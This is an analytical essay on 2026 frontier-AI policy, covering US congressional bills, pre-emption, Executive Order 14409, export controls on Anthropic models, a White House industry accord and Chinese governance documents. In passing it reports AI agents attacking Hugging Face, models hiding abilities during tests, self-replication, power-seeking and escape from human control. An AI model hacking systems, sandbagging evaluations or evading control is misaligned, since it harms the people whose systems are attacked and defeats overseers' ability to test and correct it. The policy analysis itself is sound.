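Members of Congress have written AI bills far stricter than any law a state has enacted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer on 4 December, compares three of them. The table adds the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed.

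| Proposal | What the government could do | Sponsors | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Require outside audits and block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Trahan (Democrat) | Summary published 19 November |
| SAFE AI Act | Test models from inside companies, set safety standards, block releases and limit the pace of development | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Discussion draft, meaning a text published for comment |
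| MONITOR Act | License each advanced model before release, relying on independent testers | Schiff (Democrat) | Announced 3 December |
| Ban on superintelligence | Prohibit its development and deployment permanently | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Announced 3 September |

The first three would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues rank the SAFE AI Act as the strongest because government staff would test models themselves, both before a company used a model internally and before it sold one. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders.

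The SAFE AI Act is also the first bill to directly address recursive self-improvement. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the resources that go into building them, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. In practice, the center could forbid a company from fully automating its AI research. Another bill would only have the center monitor how well AI systems can develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. That bill would require much less of companies, and officials would learn from the monitoring whether the stronger power was needed.

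Strong measures are not necessarily likely to become law. Federal safety standards, the power to block a release and liability for harm resemble the parts of SB 1047 that its opponents fought hardest. Hashim and colleagues also identify a timing problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act's other measures would start only after 18 months. If the act became law later than 20 July 2027, those measures would begin under the next president, who takes office on 20 January 2029. That president could deny them adequate staff before they had applied to any company.

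Sanders and Casar would prohibit the technology rather than set standards for it, so they have to define what they would ban. Their definition covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", as well as systems capable enough to dominate people, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The word "match" extends the ban to AI at roughly human level, which several companies say they intend to build. A regulator would also need a way to tell, before training finished, whether a model would meet that definition. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Casar replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As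 Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The ban had no Republican sponsor when Sanders and Casar announced it.

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, could apply to fewer incidents than its title suggests. It would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Penalties for defying an emergency order would reach $20 million a day. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill defines an incident as an event outside structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the shutdown power might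 not have applied.

The thresholds in these bills could also become outdated quickly. Lieu and Moran's bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train, the same figure that DeepSeek's cheap model had made look doubtful in SB 1047. The original FRONTIER Act instead uses a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations and counts later modifications as well as the first training run, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by dividing one large project into smaller ones, but the bill would still not cover a capable model built with much less computing power.

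### How pre-emption changed in six months

All three bills that Transformer compares would leave stricter state laws in force. The leading federal proposal in June would have suspended many of them for three years. It was a draft called the Great American AI Act, published by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would have overridden state laws aimed specifically at how developers build models, but states could still have regulated how people used AI.

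Supporters of frontier AI regulation disagreed about whether the trade was worth making. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but thought the pre-emption clause made it harmful on balance. Roll Call (2026) reported that campaigners ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to reject a ban on state AI laws. By mid-June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, had signed a letter opposing the three-year override.

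The first FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan took from this draft in July, had a narrower clause. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the areas that SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 cover. On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan published a summary that included what she called "floor preemption", which overrides only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors took the same position that day. Representative Sara Jacobs called their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

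The change protects the state laws, but it may lose votes. Companies mainly wanted a federal law because it would give them a single set of rules, and a floor instead adds federal duties to the state ones. Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's revision by early December. A floor could also lead to lawsuits over what counts as more protective. For example, a court might have to decide whether a 72-hour deadline for incident reports protects people better than an annual audit. A weak federal law with a floor would change little for residents of California or New York, while a weak law with a ceiling would take away the protections their state laws give them.

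### Committees, votes and the new caucus

A federal bill must normally pass through a committee before it reaches a vote, and committees protect their jurisdiction. The Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees, because it covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curriculums and job training as well as safety, so its drafters split it up. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Splitting the draft helped the less controversial parts advance, but it meant the safety rules needed support of their own.

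IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the two authors, Obernolte and Trahan, were prominent on one of that committee's subcommittees but had no leadership role on the full committee, whose chair decides which bills get a hearing. The Kill Switch Act went to the Homeland Security Committee. In July, the Senate Commerce Committee postponed its work on AI bills because members could not agree on a package. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that a separate bill by Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar was still far from a deal that autumn.

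One remedy would be a special committee for AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January, has not ruled one out, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint House-Senate committee. He lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not taken a position.

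The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is easier to create because it takes no power from anyone. A caucus is a voluntary group of members that can't formally vote on a bill or send one to the floor. This one already has more than two dozen members. Its co-chairs are Don Beyer of the SAFE AI Act, Nathaniel Moran of the Kill Switch Act, and George Whitesides, who co-leads the bill to monitor self-improving AI. The caucus gives them a place to merge their three competing proposals. It also gives other members colleagues to take cues from, which mattered a good deal in Zelizer's experiments with state legislators.

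Such work can take a long time. The previous Congress had a bipartisan House task force on AI with 24 members, led by Obernolte and Lieu. In April 2026 the two introduced a bill combining more than 20 earlier proposals, which has not become law. Schumer organised nine closed-door forums on AI in 2023, when he was Senate majority leader, but bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI systems and personal data failed afterwards despite support from both parties. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) partly blame the secrecy, while Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations.

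The new Congress will have more Democrats but not enough to legislate alone. They hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, a minority's power to prevent a vote. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and, if they end up with 259 House seats as currently counted, 31 Republican representatives. Only one Republican, Celeste Maloy, has put her name to any of the three bills that Transformer compares. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that bipartisan interest will create openings but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

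Some members hope to act sooner, in the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress. Lieu wants his Kill Switch Act to pass then, and his election as chair of the House Democrats in November should help him get a hearing. Bills that have not passed by 3 January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Schiff's office announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, so the Senate has only a month to consider a complete licensing system. Schiff probably published the bill to set the terms of debate for 2027.

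### Britain's single gatekeeper

In the UK, a bill faces fewer obstacles once ministers support it. The government normally controls the House of Commons and its timetable, and the House of Lords can delay a bill but rarely defeats one outright. Labour won a majority of 174 in 2024 and could pass a frontier AI law faster than Congress could. Ministers promised binding rules for the most powerful systems, but the government has not introduced a bill to create them.

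ControlAI's supporters therefore tried to add their emergency shutdown power to a government bill already before Parliament, through an amendment called NC12 ("new clause 12"). This resembles adding a clause to the American defence act, but committee leaders there can put a member's clause into the final text even if the president has no interest in it. A British clause needs either a minister's consent or a rebellion by the government's own MPs. Given the majority Labour won in 2024, nearly 90 of its MPs would have had to vote with a united opposition to defeat the government. The 47 or so MPs who backed ControlAI came from several parties and were far too few.

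NC12 had not become law by 5 May 2026, and what happened to it afterwards is unconfirmed. Unless ministers accepted it, it almost certainly failed. A failed amendment can still be useful, because a minister usually has to explain in public why the government will not accept it. Supporters can quote that explanation in later debates, especially if an incident has made it look complacent.

### What makes some legislatures faster

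Fewer veto points (stages at which someone can stop a bill) and narrower proposals seem to explain most of the difference in speed. Party control probably matters too. The evidence that expert staff matter is the weakest.

The best evidence that narrower proposals are more likely to pass comes from California. SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author, governor and majority party, and the legislature's staff hardly changed. SB 1047, the stricter bill, failed, and the milder SB 53 became law a year later. Narrowing the bill may not have been the only cause, since Governor Newsom may also have changed his mind because his experts had reported or because rival states were acting. But New York's governor asked for similar cuts within months. A narrow bill can still fail if someone with influence over the majority party objects, as happened in Utah.

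Veto points help to explain why the states are ahead of Congress. A state bill needs approval from committees, two chambers and a governor. A federal bill also needs 60 votes in the Senate, and a broad one may have to satisfy eight House committees. Veto points are less useful for explaining Britain, where the government could act almost alone but has not. Having few veto points speeds up a proposal that the people in charge already want. An outside group then has fewer people to persuade, but also fewer places to turn if they refuse.

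Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers in California, New York and Illinois when the frontier AI laws passed. This fits Jacobson and colleagues' finding that Democratic state legislators were much more willing than Republicans to support formal regulation. But in Utah, Republicans on the House committee raised no objection to a similar bill until the White House did, which suggests that the partisan division comes partly from national politics and could change with the next Republican leader. Democratic support has also been inconsistent, since one Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 and another signed the replacement of Colorado's law.

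The effect of expert staff is hard to separate from the effect of party. The three states with frontier laws have large professional legislatures, while Utah's meets part-time. Legislators in better-resourced legislatures were also more likely to respond to Schiff and Schiff's emails about AI. But Congress has more staff than any state legislature and has passed no frontier AI law. Staff may help a legislature write a workable bill without making it more likely to pass one.

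The next year could help show which of these explanations is right. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues. If those with small, part-time legislatures pass frontier AI laws in 2027, party control would look more important than legislative staff. Fiefia will enter the Utah Senate, where his bill died. If he reintroduces it and the White House stays silent this time, the result will show how much its letter mattered.

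## How far do heads of government and security agencies take them up?

A president or prime minister can sometimes act within weeks on an idea that, as a bill, could wait years in Congress for the support of committee chairs and 60 senators. Few people have to agree, and ministers can often redirect money the legislature has already approved. Security agencies also see secret evidence, such as how well foreign hackers are using a new model, so they may recognise a danger before any public incident reveals it.

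These advantages also make executive action easier to reverse. A successor can revoke an order with a signature and redirect the money again, and outsiders can't easily defend a policy when the evidence for it is secret. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026 as Executive Order 14409, closes with typical provisions that make it depend on available funds and give nobody a right to enforce it in court. A campaign group therefore couldn't sue under the order if the next president ignored it.

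### How Britain's institute began

In March 2023, the British government promised a "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation in a white paper that proposed no new regulator. On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement after the meeting listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. In a speech that October, Sunak said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely.

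The money came from £100 million that the government had announced in April for a Foundation Model Taskforce, largely to help Britain build and adopt its own AI models. In June Sunak appointed its chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned in the *Financial Times* that companies were racing towards "God-like AI". Under Hogarth the taskforce concentrated instead on safety research and testing. Without needing a new law, it became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted the Bletchley summit.

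The prime minister's office probably made a large difference, since the governing party and Parliament did not change between March and June. But the public debate did. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and at the end of May hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The United States also announced its own testing institute in the same week as Britain. A British institute might therefore have appeared without Sunak, though probably later and with less money.

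### What survived the 2024 election

Labour defeated the Conservatives in July 2024 and kept the institute, with changes.

| | Under the Conservatives | Under Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute, from February 2025 |
| Technical staff | Just over 30 in May 2024 | More than 100 in 2025 |
| Budget | £100 million to start the taskforce | About £66 million a year |
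| Remit | Misuse, harms to society, loss of control | Misuse including crime, loss of control; bias and free speech excluded |
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry, no statute | The same |

Labour narrowed the institute's remit when it changed the name, but the part it removed concerned present harms. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and he added a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. Research on loss of control continued, and in July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

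In August 2024 Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh that it later revived. So the institute did not survive merely because the new government had overlooked it. By then it had expert staff and working relationships with AI companies, and Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, which officials would need technical help to write. In 2025 the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's AI adviser, which gave the institute direct access to the prime minister.

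This is good evidence that the institute could survive a change of party, but weak evidence that it could survive a hostile minister. Labour planned to give it a statutory basis but has not introduced the bill, so a minister could still close it without a vote in Parliament.

### From Biden's order to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute survived the change from President Biden to a much less friendly successor. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results. In the same week, the Commerce Department announced the institute as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards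 agency.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, now lists it as defunct. But the Commerce Department had created the institute using powers it already held, so revoking the order did not close the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also asked it to assess foreign AI systems.

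The reporting duties disappeared while the testing office remained, although Congress had passed no law specifically to create either. One likely reason is that a testing office gives a new administration expertise it can use for its own purposes. The British case fits this explanation. Advocates who expect a change of government may therefore do better to ask for staff than for an executive order that puts duties on companies.

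CAISI survived, but it has little power. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes it as underfunded and without a confirmed director. CAISI tests frontier models under agreements with their developers but cannot restrict a model. Executive Order 14409 does not mention CAISI and gives NIST's director only a consulting role. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer when Axios' *AI+ Government* asked about the omission. The order gives the main technical judgement to the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

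### Executive Order 14409

The order followed months of argument inside the administration. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown in April how quickly a model could find software flaws, and officials discussed whether the government should examine such models before release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made this review mandatory. A later draft gave the government 90 days of access, and Trump abandoned it in May.

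The version the president signed on 2 June is voluntary and allows up to 30 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. A president needs fewer people to agree than a legislature does, but his staff can weaken a proposal much as legislators can, and here they did so within weeks and largely in private.

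The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a process in which the NSA would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether a model it was still building met that definition. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not let officials refuse a release at any step.

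A White House official told Semafor that agencies had finished the framework on time, on 1 August (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). People familiar with the plans expected the framework to resemble tests already under way, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see the details before a briefing that month. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

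Meeting that deadline was an improvement on the administration's earlier record. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the Commerce Department had been due to publish a review identifying state AI laws it considered onerous. The department had also been ordered to write rules tying broadband money to states' AI laws. Executives can announce policies quickly, but agencies still have to carry them out. When a framework is secret, outsiders can confirm that officials finished it but can learn little about whether its tests are any good.

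### Does a developer need approval to release a model?

No published federal rule requires general approval before a frontier model is released. The June order prevents officials from reading one of its sections as authority to create a licence. That is narrower than ruling out mandatory licensing, which is how The Standard describes the order. Officials keep their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

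On 12 June, the department imposed export controls on two released Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, which was available to the public, and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5, which was available to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models, and the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

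Anthropic and the Trump administration disagree about how dangerous Fable 5 was. Anthropic argued that other available models could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, and the Atlantic Council reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem. Neither side published enough evidence for outsiders to judge who is right.

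On 26 June, the department let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports Lutnick's announcement that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" the model. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The agreement was private, so other developers could not tell what would have kept them from facing similar controls.

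In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

Commentators drew different conclusions from these events. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that developers now needed government permission to release a frontier model, and called the result the worst version of a licensing regime. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) interpreted them as the beginning of government control over frontier releases. The Atlantic Council emphasised that there was no clear public process for restricting a model.

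These accounts are compatible if one separates law from practice. Developers do not have to apply for approval before a release, but the government has shown that it can force a model off the market afterwards, which gives them a strong reason to ask first. For a few weeks in June, the Commerce Department also required a licence for foreign access to two models. Companies are therefore under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests, but no one has seen the criteria or application procedure that a licensing system would have.

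This is close to the conditional power that some safety advocates had proposed, but without a defined trigger. Transformer, which accepts that dangerous models may need government oversight, found it hard to tell whether the order was motivated by safety or by hostility to Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for foreign adversaries, while the Commerce Department kept its testing agreement with Anthropic. A published trigger would help a court distinguish a real emergency from a political dispute.

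The Atlantic Council proposes that Congress require a written finding of broad and continuing harm before the government suspends a widely used model. The finding would go to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days without new evidence. CAISI would do the safety reviews, and the Commerce Department could restrict a model only on the basis of CAISI's written finding. However, companies might share less with CAISI if what they disclosed could be used to shut down their products.

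### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed a one-page accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promised internal controls, an internal team to make sure they work, an independent external auditor and oversight by its board. The controls would monitor dangers such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems.

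Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its chair. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what government should do about them. It is also expected to examine how companies report AI incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* outlines the careers of the other leaders named in October, who run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology research and the federal personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

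The accord had no dates until officials met the companies on 3 December. The table combines the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) with the expected report.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Each company has minimum standards for those controls, and aims for an independent board committee to have reviewed its compliance |
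| About 1 February 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force reports |

Anyone can check in January which companies have hired an auditor. But Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies face no penalty for missing a date and have no deadline for completing an audit. No one has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover. A company could meet the December deadline even if its auditor only reviewed paperwork and tested no models.

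Under the accord, the six companies could have auditors by New Year, while Illinois will not require independent audits until 2028. But the accord is weaker than the Illinois requirement, which will be law, because the companies can dismiss their auditors whenever they choose. If most of them complete an audit and publish the main findings, the accord will have moved beyond endorsement; a board meeting and a press release would be much less convincing evidence of that.

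The next step may leave even more to the companies. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the Force may let them set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model well because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees such an organisation for American stockbrokers. The commission has legal power over that organisation and can reject its rules. Without a public agency holding similar power, an AI version would depend on the companies to discipline one another.

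### China's leadership and its experts

In China, a proposal may need support from fewer people than in either democracy, but outsiders see less of how it gets that support. One channel is the Politburo, the group of about two dozen senior officials who run the Communist Party. It holds study sessions with invited experts, and heard lectures on AI from the computer scientist Gao Wen in October 2018 and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University in April 2025. Ministries also have expert committees, such as the one on AI governance that the science ministry set up in 2019, chaired by the Tsinghua University professor Xue Lan.

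Several official documents mention loss of control or more advanced AI.

| Date | Source | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Politburo study session | AI should be safe, reliable and controllable |
| September 2021 | Ethical norms from the science ministry's committee | AI should always remain under human control, and people should be able to halt it |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting | China should develop artificial general intelligence and guard against its risks |
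| July 2024 | Central Committee decision on reform | China should create a system for overseeing AI safety |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework from a national standards committee | Future AI might replicate itself, seek power and try to take control from humans |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | China should build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
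| October 2025 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | The state should strengthen AI risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight |

The subject has moved from general principles into a party decision and then a national law, although the law mentions AI oversight only in broad terms. A technical committee gave the most explicit description of loss of control. The leaders' own statements are vaguer and combine a warning about risk with an instruction to develop the technology, so it is hard to tell how much of the experts' concern reached the leaders.

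The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a call for AI *anquan* can refer to an uncontrollable system, a data leak or politically forbidden content. Context sometimes helps clarify the meaning. The 2024 reform decision mentions AI alongside natural disasters and biological hazards, which suggests that the drafters had more than censorship in mind.

China's existing controls show its priorities more clearly. Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment for public AI services that could influence opinion, and in practice companies wait for clearance before a launch. China therefore comes closer than the United States to requiring approval before release. But the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also supervises online speech, and much of the testing concerns what a chatbot may say about politics. Such testing does not necessarily detect a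 model that hides its abilities during a test.

It's also unclear whether experts changed the leaders' minds. The party does not publish the lectures or the discussion that follows. Leaders may invite an expert to advise them, or to explain to senior officials a policy they have already chosen. Outsiders have neither an earlier draft of the July 2024 decision without the sentence on AI nor a later memo from an expert asking for it, which together would be strong evidence of influence.

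Xi Jinping has led the party since 2012, so there has been no change of leader to test whether the policy in these documents would outlast its sponsors. Continuity may help a long-term programme, since officials don't have to plan around the next election. But if the leadership changed its mind, no opposition party or independent court could preserve the old policy.

### What a national security framing keeps and what it drops

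Both testing institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025 and kept operating. A security purpose probably made them easier to defend to politicians who associated AI safety with regulation or censorship. They might have survived without the new names, though, since both governments had other reasons to want people who could test advanced models.

In Britain, the new framing preserved the longer-term part of the work. The institute dropped its work on bias but continued to study loss of control, partly because its researchers already had projects on it. In the United States, the June order is much narrower. The NSA tests models for "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide which ones the order covers. A model that could do most AI research without human help, but was no better at hacking than its predecessor, would fall outside the definition even though it could bring recursive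 self-improvement closer.

The order's supporters could reply that hacking is a danger the government can measure now, and that the same agencies could add other tests later. A model that hacks well would also be better able to escape human control. But officials have little reason to expand tests that outsiders can't see, and within two weeks of the order, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) found that broader AI safety was not its main concern. The priorities the White House sent Congress in March were even further from long-term risk. WPXI lists them as child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education.

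The September accord is wider in one respect. Under the December plan, companies' controls should monitor models' alignment to keep the models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. This reflects a concern about what AI agents may do on their own as well as what criminals may do with them, and the agents' attack on Hugging Face that summer is the obvious explanation. The administration accepted this broader purpose in a non-binding document.

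Competition with other countries is a harder limit on uptake. Clayton has rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, arguing that other countries would continue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force's charter calls for protection against AI threats but also against overregulation that could hold back innovation. Officials who think this way may accept tests, incident reports and better cyber defences, which need not slow American companies much. They are likely to refuse a moratorium or a ban on superintelligence unless they believe rivals would stop too.

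Clayton also argues that consumer protection and product liability laws can already deal with AI's harms. Those laws mostly compensate people after an injury, though they may also deter companies from selling faulty products. But no court could make up for a catastrophe that killed most of the people who could sue or bankrupted the company responsible.

Changes of policy in Washington also have drawbacks, even when the government later returns to an earlier idea. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the June order and a national security memorandum issued the same week as a move away from the administration's earlier permissiveness. Newsday quotes Senator Mark Warner's complaint that the administration was belatedly rebuilding what it had "hastily dismantled". He has a point, although Trump's order is quite different from Biden's, which required reports from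 developers instead of relying on their cooperation.

Congress, not the president, initiated the most forward-looking American security measure, the Defense Department's steering committee on artificial general intelligence. A president could immediately set up a similar body for civilian agencies and tell CAISI to test whether models can automate AI research. For that work to continue under a president with no interest in it, Congress would probably have to write it into law and fund it.

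## Who carries proposals into government, and does money decide who is heard?

Officials who want to act on long-term AI risk seldom have anyone on staff who can write the proposal. In October 2026, apparently no House member had a personal aide who worked only on AI (Irwin 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...*). Representative Nathaniel Moran was about to hire the first, as a fellow. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, says congressional staff often ask for help after being told only that their boss "wants to do something on AI."

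Several kinds of outside group fill this gap. Think tanks bring drafted text, and donor-funded fellows bring staff time and expertise. Campaign groups offer public support that makes a position politically safer to take. AI companies have technical information that few others have, and they can consent to a rule or fight it. The table rates the evidence for one case of each.

| Carrier | Case | Evidence |
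|---|---|---|
| Think tank | A RAND researcher's plan to license advanced AI, 2023 | Strong that it reached Congress, weak that it changed anything |
| Funded fellow | The GAIN AI Act on chip sales, 2025 | Weak, since the senator's office merely hosted a fellow |
| Campaign group | NC12, the British shutdown amendment, 2026 | Fairly strong on who helped to write it, but no known effect on law |
| AI company | Outside checks in the White House accord, 2026 | Weak on whose idea it was, strong that the companies' consent was necessary |

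In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, emailed a detailed licensing plan to members of a policy network. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email to Politico, which described it in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). By that October, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had included a licensing requirement in their framework for AI legislation, though it never became law. But the chief executives of OpenAI and RAND, Sam Altman and Jason Matheny, had also urged Congress to require licences, and only a comparison of the texts could show whether Alstott's plan influenced the framework.

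The evidence that fellows carry long-term proposals into government is weaker still. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips, and senators later added it to their version of the annual defence act. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Fellows do help to write policy documents. One from TechCongress, an older programme that has placed 140 people, helped to write an antitrust report on digital markets while working for the Speaker of the House, according to Roll Call's *Trading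 startups for statutes* (2026). However, that report dealt with present harms.

ControlAI's part in NC12 is easier to establish. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, wrote the amendment with the group's input and proposed it with other MPs on 18 March 2026 as an addition to a cyber security bill. His co-sponsors included John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and the Conservative Desmond Swayne, both of whom had signed ControlAI's statement. Their support made it harder to see Sobel as speaking for one faction. This account comes from lgonza and the co-author, who are allied with ControlAI, but anyone can check the sponsors in Parliament's records.

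AI companies' influence is the hardest to trace, because much of what they tell officials comes in private briefings. The closest thing to a traceable case began on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Seventeen days later, six companies promised President Trump that they would hire external auditors. The timing is consistent with Amodei having influenced that promise, but an external auditor is not the same as an evaluator working inside the company, and Illinois law already required audits. The accord has no legal force, so it depends on the companies' consent.

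### The criticism of funded fellowships

Most of the argument about money and long-term risk has been about fellows. Politico reported in October 2023 that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the foundation's money. The foundation is closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that uses data to decide how to do the most good and has made extinction from AI one of its main concerns.

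Three senators who led AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also gave tens of millions of dollars to established think tanks, including RAND. In the same month, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded AI groups had appeared in Washington within a few months, most of them linked to effective altruism.

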